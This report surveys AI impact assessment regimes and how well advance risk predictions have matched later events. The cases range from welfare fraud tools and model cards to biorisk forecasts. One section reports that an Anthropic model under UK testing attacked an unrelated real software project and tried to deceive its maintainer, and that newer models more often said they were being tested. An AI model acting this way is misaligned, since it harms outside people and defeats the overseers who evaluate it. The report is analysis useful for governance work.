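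Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, explains that these deployers include public bodies, private companies that deliver public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or certain kinds of insurance. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who could be affected and how, which people will oversee the system, and what will happen if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must then notify the regulator, but it does not need approval.

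This duty was to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date, 2 December 2027, applies to the uses that Article 27 covers. Until then, a European welfare agency still has to assess its fraud tool under data protection law. If the residual risk is still high, the agency must consult the data protection authority before it starts, and the authority can forbid the processing.

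The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a method called HUDERIA in 2024 to support its treaty on AI. An assessor first looks for risk factors in the system's purpose, design and setting, and uses them to decide how thorough the rest of the assessment should be. The assessor then consults affected people, rates each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and plans how to prevent or repair it. These ratings are closer to the UN criteria than Canada's points are. But the method is voluntary.

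An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires American federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, complete an impact assessment that includes an independent review, and have someone sign to accept the risk. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must stop using any such system that does not meet the minimum requirements.

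However, the agency's chief AI officer can waive any of those requirements for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing that meeting the requirement would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary. An exception for emergencies is reasonable, and publication should discourage careless use of it. But the officer is also responsible for promoting AI use in the agency, and nobody outside the agency has to approve the waiver.

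California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but developers don't need official approval to release a model.

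| Rules | Who assesses | When | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Federal departments | During design and again before use | The department's head at Level III, the Treasury Board at Level IV |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some companies | Before first use, from December 2027 | The deployer; the regulator only receives notice |
| HUDERIA | Anyone who adopts the method | Throughout a system's life | Nobody, unless national law provides for it |
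| US memorandum | Federal agencies | Before high-impact use, then periodically | The agency, which can also waive requirements |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Before or at release | The developer |

In most of these cases, the organisation that wants to use or sell the system also decides whether the assessment is good enough. The assessment can still influence that decision, mainly because other people can read it.

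### Staged release

An organisation can also limit harm through staged release, which means releasing a system to a few people first and widening access as evidence comes in. This is useful when an assessor can learn nothing more from tests, because it limits how many people a mistake can affect.

Suppose the agency tries the fraud tool on 10,000 claims instead of a million. It can expect about 200 flags, 100 of them wrong, and can set the payment system to accept no more than 200. If none of the 100 wrongly flagged households loses its home, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3 per cent on the chance that a wrong flag leads to that loss. At full use, with 10,000 wrong flags a year, up to 300 households could still lose their homes. The trial has therefore ruled out a catastrophe, but the agency should next expand to perhaps 50,000 claims rather than the full million.

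The trial must also last long enough for harms to appear. If an eviction takes five months, none that the tool causes will happen during a six-week pilot, however harmful the tool is. An agency that expands the tool's use after such a pilot has evidence only that the software runs.

Exempting pilots from the rules can leave a gap, because the people in them can suffer real harm. The American memorandum exempts certain small, time-limited pilots from its minimum requirements. Canada's directive applies to any pilot whose output contributes to decisions about real clients. The Canadian rule seems better, at least for benefits, because a household that loses its payment in a pilot is as short of money as one that loses it later.

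AI companies have also released models in stages. In 2019, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and looked for signs of misuse between releases. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview was also a stage, but it was meant to help defenders. Staged release helps less when a company publishes a model's weights, because it cannot withdraw them if a stage goes badly. A company also learns little from early stages about harms that only a rare, skilled attacker would cause, since such an attacker may wait for the wider release.

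### Models without a known use

An impact assessment limits uncertainty mainly by specifying how the system will be used, which the provider of a general-purpose model cannot do. Almost every question in Canada's questionnaire is written for a particular decision about particular clients. A provider that tried to answer for all its customers would have to rate the impacts on income, health and liberty as anywhere from none to very high.

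One response is to assess each use separately. Under Canada's guide, a department must complete an assessment if it uses a language model to summarise clients' information for officials who decide on eligibility, but not if it uses the same model to summarise a news article. This sensibly focuses the work on consequential uses. However, hundreds of deployers may end up assessing the same model, each with little information about how it works.

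Some of the questions then become hard to answer, because a department may have no way to find out whether the training data represents its clients or whether the provider has recently changed the model. A model change could alter thousands of decisions even if the department's own software stays the same, so the contract should at least require notice of changes. The department can also rerun a fixed set of old cases every week and compare the results.

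Politicians have also criticised placing the whole burden on deployers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of British MPs and peers, found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Deployers often have less power and fewer resources, and are not in the best position to identify risks. The committee wants the responsibility to fall on whoever can best prevent the harm.

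That principle is a reason to divide the work between the provider and the deployer. The provider can measure the model's capabilities, set conditions of use, monitor for misuse and warn its customers about known weaknesses. The deployer can find out who its clients are and what happens to them after an error. Neither assessment is sufficient alone, and both can miss a harm that arises from many deployments at once, such as the same error in every hospital that uses a model. Only the provider or a regulator could notice such a pattern, and only if deployers report their failures to them.

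### Proxies, self-assessment and absent claimants

Some scholars who support impact assessments also criticise them sharply. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue that assessors construct "impacts" to stand in for harms, and that these impacts may match the harms poorly. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, the paper's conditions for a useful assessment include that impacts represent harms as closely as possible and that a forum can compel developers to change a system in response to the findings.

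For the fraud tool, the natural impact to measure is the share of flags that are wrong, because the agency already has the data. But a vendor could reduce that share from 50 to 40 per cent by wrongly flagging fewer well-paid claimants, who have savings. The worst harm would stay the same, because the tool would still wrongly flag as many claimants who would lose their homes.

Assessors have to use some proxies because the harm has not happened yet. But an agency can check how good its proxy is by phoning a sample of wrongly flagged households six months later and asking what happened to them. It could then choose a better measure, such as weeks without income. The forum is harder to provide. It might be a court, a regulator or a legislature, but it needs the power to make the agency act.

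In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the law professor Andrew Selbst argues that a company will interpret its duties in ways that suit its own interests and habits. Its staff want to finish the product, its lawyers want to avoid creating evidence of known dangers, and the assessment can turn into a form that someone fills in at the end. The repeated paragraph in the Canadian document is what one would expect from that process, even though it came from a government department that had no product to sell.

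Selbst still thinks assessments are worth requiring. An assessment done without the developer would miss most of the information about the system. A legal duty can also strengthen the position of employees who already want to raise concerns, and legislators can learn from the documents how companies make decisions. These benefits are possible even if some assessments are dishonest, as long as outsiders can see enough to tell the good ones from the bad. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) also calls impact assessment a promising model for governing algorithms, but warns against defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical measures.

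The people an AI system affects often have no part in assessing it. Canada's questionnaire asks whether the department consulted the clients the system will affect most and those it will harm, and requires an explanation if it did not. But the consultation questions together are worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points. The other questions are worth 67 points, and a department needs only 62 for the full deduction, so it can earn the full deduction without consulting anyone.

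*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), an early American proposal, gave affected people a stronger role. Its process for public agencies includes a review before purchase, public disclosure, a comment period, and a further period in which people can challenge the agency on due process grounds. The comments could change what an assessor believes. In the worked example, the group that knew about the lost tenancies was a housing charity.

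Consultation also has limits, because future claimants do not know that a tool will flag them, people in a housing crisis have little time for public meetings, and an organised group may speak for only some of the people affected. An agency could start with people its own records show it has wrongly investigated. Paying them for their time would probably improve the assessment more than another round of comments from consultants.

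### Whether assessments change decisions

There is little systematic evidence on how often an assessment stops or changes a deployment. Organisations seldom announce systems they decided not to build, so the public record omits some cases where an assessment worked. It also omits systems that should have been assessed but never were.

One of the better studies of compliance is about a related requirement, the bias audit. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish one each year. Wright, Muenster and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. That discretion is a weakness, because an outsider cannot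 tell an exempt employer from one that ignored the rule.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set a goal to "increase and verify" departments' compliance. It proposed that, before a system goes into use, a senior official in the department approve the assessment and send the Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the rules. The Secretariat would then publish a yearly overview. These changes would make missing assessments easier to find, though the Secretariat would still be relying on departments' own accounts of their systems.

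Courts have sometimes given an assessment more legal weight than its author intended. In 2020, the Court of Appeal for England and Wales ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully in public places. One reason was that the police's data protection impact assessment had wrongly assumed that the technology did not infringe people's right to privacy, and so had not properly assessed the risks. Because the assessment was written down, the judges had a specific mistake to examine. But by then the police had scanned many people's faces, and the ruling required a campaigner who was willing to sue.

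Elsewhere, organisations have abandoned systems after a trial or an outside audit, as Amsterdam did with its welfare pilot. It is often unclear how much the assessment contributed to the decision and how much was due to the trial, the press or a change of political leadership. A department may also add human review because the questionnaire put its system at Level III. The assessment has then changed the system, but nobody would report it as having stopped a deployment.

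In its September 2026 report, the British committee treats existing law as weak in the period before deployment. It lists regulators' evaluation and testing of systems before they reach the market among the problems with current protections, and considers prior approval for high-risk activities as one remedy. The committee calls for an AI bill and a new regulator, with the most dangerous uses banned and others regulated according to risk.

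Prior approval would separate the person who writes the assessment from the person who decides whether it is good enough. It would also be slow and expensive if it covered every system, and a regulator without enough technical staff might approve whatever it received. Canada's directive suggests a compromise by requiring outside approval only at the highest level. This works only if the scoring puts the most dangerous systems at that level. Under the current weights, a system would have to score at least 76 per cent of all the points before it needed the Treasury Board's approval.

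## How well advance assessments have matched later events

Assessments are hard to check against later events, because a good assessment changes those events. Suppose 100 welfare agencies each plan to buy a fraud detection tool, and 40 of the tools have a fault that would cause families to lose their homes. Assessors find the fault in 30 tools, and the agencies fix it. The assessors miss it in the other ten, which go into use, and reporters later uncover ten scandals. Someone who judged the assessments by the scandals would score them zero out of ten, although the assessors caught three-quarters of the faulty tools.

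The absence of a scandal is no easier to interpret. The assessors may have caught every fault, the tools may never have had any, or families who were harmed may not have told anyone. For rare disasters, it would also take too long to find out whether an assessment was right, since many years can pass without one even if nobody does anything to prevent it.

A fair test of advance assessments needs predictions written before the system went into use and specific enough to be wrong. Evaluators then have to compare every prediction with what happened, including predictions about systems that caused no trouble, and allow for safeguards that the assessment led to. If an assessor predicts that 600 households will lose their payments and the agency responds by adding a reviewer, the prediction is not wrong just because only 200 lose them. Evaluators should also count overestimates as errors, because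 a false alarm can keep a useful system out of use. Hardly anyone has tested AI assessments this way, but environmental researchers have tried it with assessments of mines, buildings and other large projects.

### Audits of environmental predictions

Researchers can audit an environmental impact statement by measuring the project's effects years after construction and comparing them with the statement's predictions.

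| Audit | What the auditors examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1987 | 239 predictions from 29 impact statements | 30% clearly close to the outcome, and almost as many accurate mainly because they were vague |
| Australia, 1991 | Testable predictions that gave a number | Average accuracy of 44% |
| United Kingdom, 2000 | 865 predictions from 28 projects | 79% of the testable predictions accurate or nearly so |

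*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000), the source of the British result, used site visits, interviews and documents to check predictions. It could test only 488 of 865, mainly because the others were vague, lacked data or depended on timing. It rated 383 as accurate or nearly accurate, which is 79 per cent of those tested but only 44 per cent of the total. The accuracy of the 377 untested predictions is unknown.

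The Australian audit also found an average accuracy of 44 per cent, which measures how close the predicted numbers came to the real ones, not how many predictions were right. Accuracy averaged 53 per cent when the impact was as bad as predicted or milder, and 33 per cent when it was worse. These averages imply that about 45 per cent of the impacts were worse than predicted, since 0.45 × 33 + 0.55 × 53 = 44. The predictions included both overestimates and underestimates, but the underestimates were further off on average. If accuracy here is the smaller number divided by the larger, 33 per cent means the impact was about three times as large as predicted.

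The American result shows that a vague prediction can be hard to prove wrong. The statements that a mine "may affect local water quality" and that a fraud tool may cause hardship will be true almost whatever happens. The welfare agency could instead predict that no more than 200 households a year will go without money for over a week, and then count how many do.

The audits differ on how often projects cause harms that nobody predicted. The British researchers found only six such impacts, and the American audit also found few. But Ralf Buckley, who ran the Australian audit, describes a different result in a collection that includes a chapter by Webster and Fittipaldi. A study of 23 Australian mining projects, chosen jointly by the mining industry and environmental groups, found that the impact statements had missed many of the impacts that occurred. These groups may have picked projects with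 a known history of trouble. Auditors who work from a list of predictions may also tend to overlook impacts that are not on it.

*Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, a professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, concludes that assessors rarely miss an impact altogether but often overestimate or underestimate it. It adds that their reports tend to leave out how uncertain the predictions are, sometimes because the writers want to seem confident.

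Assessors of AI systems should probably expect their predictions to be less accurate than those made for mines. People have dug mines for thousands of years, but AI systems are new and may be replaced every few months. However, assessors can often check their predictions sooner for AI than for mines. An agency could find out within a year how many families its AI tool had harmed, while pollution from a mine can take decades to reach a well.

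### Risks that developers name

For many AI models, the closest thing to an impact statement is a model card, a short document in which the developer describes what the model does and what could go wrong. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They compared the risks on these cards with 869 events in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and failures that relies on media reports.

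Most of the developers had not predicted any risks. Only 14 per cent of the cards had a section on risks, and most of those sections still contained the website's blank template. About 2 per cent of all the cards named an actual risk, often in words copied from another card.

| Kind of harm | Share of risks that developers named | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
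| System failures and limited ability | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 2% |

The largest gap in the developers' warnings is malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15 per cent of the incidents. Researchers covered malicious use better. It makes up 17 per cent of 967 risks collected from academic and industry frameworks, but misinformation makes up only 6 per cent, less than half its share of the incidents.

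The table is only weak evidence that developers worry too much about discrimination. Shares have to add up to 100 per cent, so developers who overlook fraud will appear too worried about the other harms they mention. Some developers may also have expected their models to discriminate and corrected them, which would partly explain why discrimination accounts for a low share of incidents.

The cards and the incidents also mostly concern different systems. If a criminal uses one company's video tool to impersonate a politician, that does not mean another developer was wrong to warn that its small speech-recognition model struggles with some accents. The database favours harms that make the news. Social, economic and environmental harms make up 18 per cent of the risks researchers identified but 4 per cent of the incidents. Rao and colleagues attribute this gap to the researchers' foresight,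 because such harms appear slowly and are hard to trace. They may be right, but an incident database cannot show whether a warning is early or mistaken.

The comparison also counts a chatbot's insult and a fatal crash as one incident each. If losses are heavy-tailed, a developer could correctly identify the most common kinds of harm and still miss the one that causes most of the damage.

### Risks that companies disclose to investors

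A later study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), compares AI incidents recorded since 2016 with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed beforehand in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies registered with the SEC must regularly disclose their material risks, and may be liable if they mislead investors. The researchers found 1,901 incidents for which a company that had supplied or used the system had filed both before and after the incident. They sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into 24 types, such as privacy violations and fraud, and checked whether the types matched.

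| Incidents | Type disclosed beforehand | Type disclosed beforehand or in the next filing |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,901 | 45% | 50% |
| System failures | 62% | 67% |
| Social system harms | 1% | 2% |

System failures include errors, false information and security flaws. Social system harms are damage to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had an incident of each type in November 2024. Its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had already disclosed. Changes to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. Alphabet had not disclosed that type of risk, and did not do so in its next filing.

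The gap between the two kinds of harm is too large to be explained by how many risks each company lists. When the researchers randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in a given year, companies appeared to have disclosed 29 per cent of social system harms in advance. The actual figure was 1 per cent.

But this is only indirect evidence about foresight, because companies write the filings for investors, and a risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company can study a harm closely and lawfully leave it out because it would cost shareholders nothing. Damage to public debate can be such a harm, since its victims can rarely sue. Amazon and Apple had seldom disclosed the relevant type of risk before their AI systems injured workers or failed users, perhaps because no single incident could noticeably affect companies that large.

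The filings can also make companies look better at foresight than they are. Almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, which a lawyer could write without anyone assessing a particular system. The share of incidents whose type the company never disclosed fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. Companies may have become better at anticipating harm, or they may have started listing every possible risk. The second explanation has a precedent in cybersecurity. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began disclosing cyber risks whether or not they were particularly exposed, and the disclosures became less useful for predicting breaches.

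Companies rarely seem to learn much from an incident, at least in these documents. For 845 incidents, the company disclosed the relevant type of risk both before and after. It left the passage unchanged in 45 per cent of these cases, and in another 44 per cent it reworded the passage without adding anything about that risk. When a company had not disclosed the type of risk before an incident, it disclosed it afterwards in only 9 per cent of cases.

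The sample also leaves out private companies. Allmendinger and colleagues link OpenAI to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, but the results include none of OpenAI's assessments. Like the model cards, the filings can show only whether someone named a type of harm in advance, not whether anyone estimated how bad it would be.

### Forecasts of an epidemic

Forecasts with numbers and dates are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with good track records. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, that would kill more than 100,000 people.

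The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year, and at 1.5 per cent if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The difference amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median participant expected no model to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than forecast. Someone who read the study as putting the risk at 0.3 per cent for now and 1.5 per cent in the 2030s would have been using the wrong figure almost from the start.

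Only the forecast of the date has had a real test. A year without such an epidemic is very likely at either level of risk, so it does little to show which estimate is correct. The experts' views on safeguards are also untested. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4 per cent if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of genetic material to screen orders and customers.

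A laboratory trial tested part of the reasoning behind such estimates. Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI and biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to try several laboratory tasks, three of which it considered central to reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people beforehand to predict how many novices would complete all three central tasks.

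| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, generalist forecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected language models to more than double the success rate, but the group that had them did slightly worse, with about four successes compared with about five in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant. If the true success rate with language models had been 27 per cent, as the median forecaster predicted, about 21 people in that group should have succeeded, so the forecast was clearly too high. But four successes are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13 per cent, so the models may have given some help that a trial of this size could not detect.

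The virologists made the worst forecasts, although they know the most about laboratory work. They may have forgotten how hard that work is for beginners, though Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and the estimates moved closer together.

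In these two studies, people underestimated how soon a model would do well on a written test and overestimated how much models would help a beginner in the laboratory. The second error casts doubt on the 1.5 per cent figure, which is based on the assumption that a high test score brings a real increase in danger. But the trial tested beginners using models from the summer of 2025, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026 or about people who already have laboratory skills.

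### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam built a tool similar to the fraud tool in this report's running example, and took more care over it than most agencies would. The tool, Smart Check, scored welfare applications to help officials decide which ones to investigate. The city left nationality, gender and age out of the scoring, consulted outside experts and tested the tool for bias on past cases.

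In those tests, the first version wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than other applicants. The developers reweighted the training data, and the gap shrank. The tool appeared reasonably fair on the evidence available before it was used.

The city then tried the tool on new applications in 2023, and bias reappeared. This time the tool wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others. It was also no better than the city's staff at choosing which applications to investigate, and the city abandoned it.

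The advance assessment correctly predicted the kind of harm, but was wrong about whether the developers had fixed it and who would be harmed. A correction that works on old cases may fail when new applicants differ from earlier ones. Chance could also explain some of the change in who was harmed, because a short pilot produces few wrong flags within any one group. Either way, retesting on the same old cases would probably not have revealed the change.

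But the assessment worked quite well as a procedure. The city treated its finding of fairness as provisional, tried the tool for a limited time and stopped when the results were poor. Since the full system never went into use, nobody knows how much harm it would have done.

### A cybersecurity test in the UK

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The model had internet access and ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. During the test, it acted against a real software project unrelated to the exercise and tried to deceive the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

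The institute presumably would have closed the internet connection if it had expected this, so it underestimated the test's own risks. It had good reasons to run a realistic test, since a model cut off from the internet may show less of what it can do. But the people put at risk included a volunteer who had not agreed to take part in the test.

When the institute later replayed the scenario, it told the model that the target was real and unrelated to the test, but the model did not attack less often. But when asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. An assessor who had relied on those answers would have underestimated the danger. Newer Claude models attacked less in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

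This was a near miss, because it caused no harm. It showed that the model would attack an outside target under those conditions, but it is little evidence of how much damage a successful attack would have done. An assessor would have to estimate that separately, from how widely the software was used and how quickly its maintainers would have noticed the attack.

### Anthropic's report on automated research

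Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. One fear is that models could then improve faster than anyone can test them. Cotra (2026) describes the threshold's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and research automation must be a plausible cause.

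According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic reported in an August 2026 risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software. The company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

Anthropic also wrote a private version, which it showed to METR, which had reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain than the public one. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative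 than "less than two".

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, so Anthropic's public report had understated how far AI might be speeding up research.

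METR estimated the speed-up separately for October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the result as progress at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. AI probably caused most of the increase. If August's central estimate of 1.97 was equally uncertain, the true speed-up was almost as likely to be above two as below it. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" was consistent with the central estimate but hid that uncertainty. EIANZ finds the same fault in environmental reports. The phrase also made the result sound less alarming, as critics of self-assessment would expect.

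To Anthropic's credit, it gave an outside reviewer the private version and much other internal data, without which nobody would know about the discrepancy. METR (2026) had already reviewed the February version of the section in May and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but attributed this to its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not to what it had observed in current ones.

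People outside Anthropic and METR still cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from what METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but it acknowledges that much of the missing evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.
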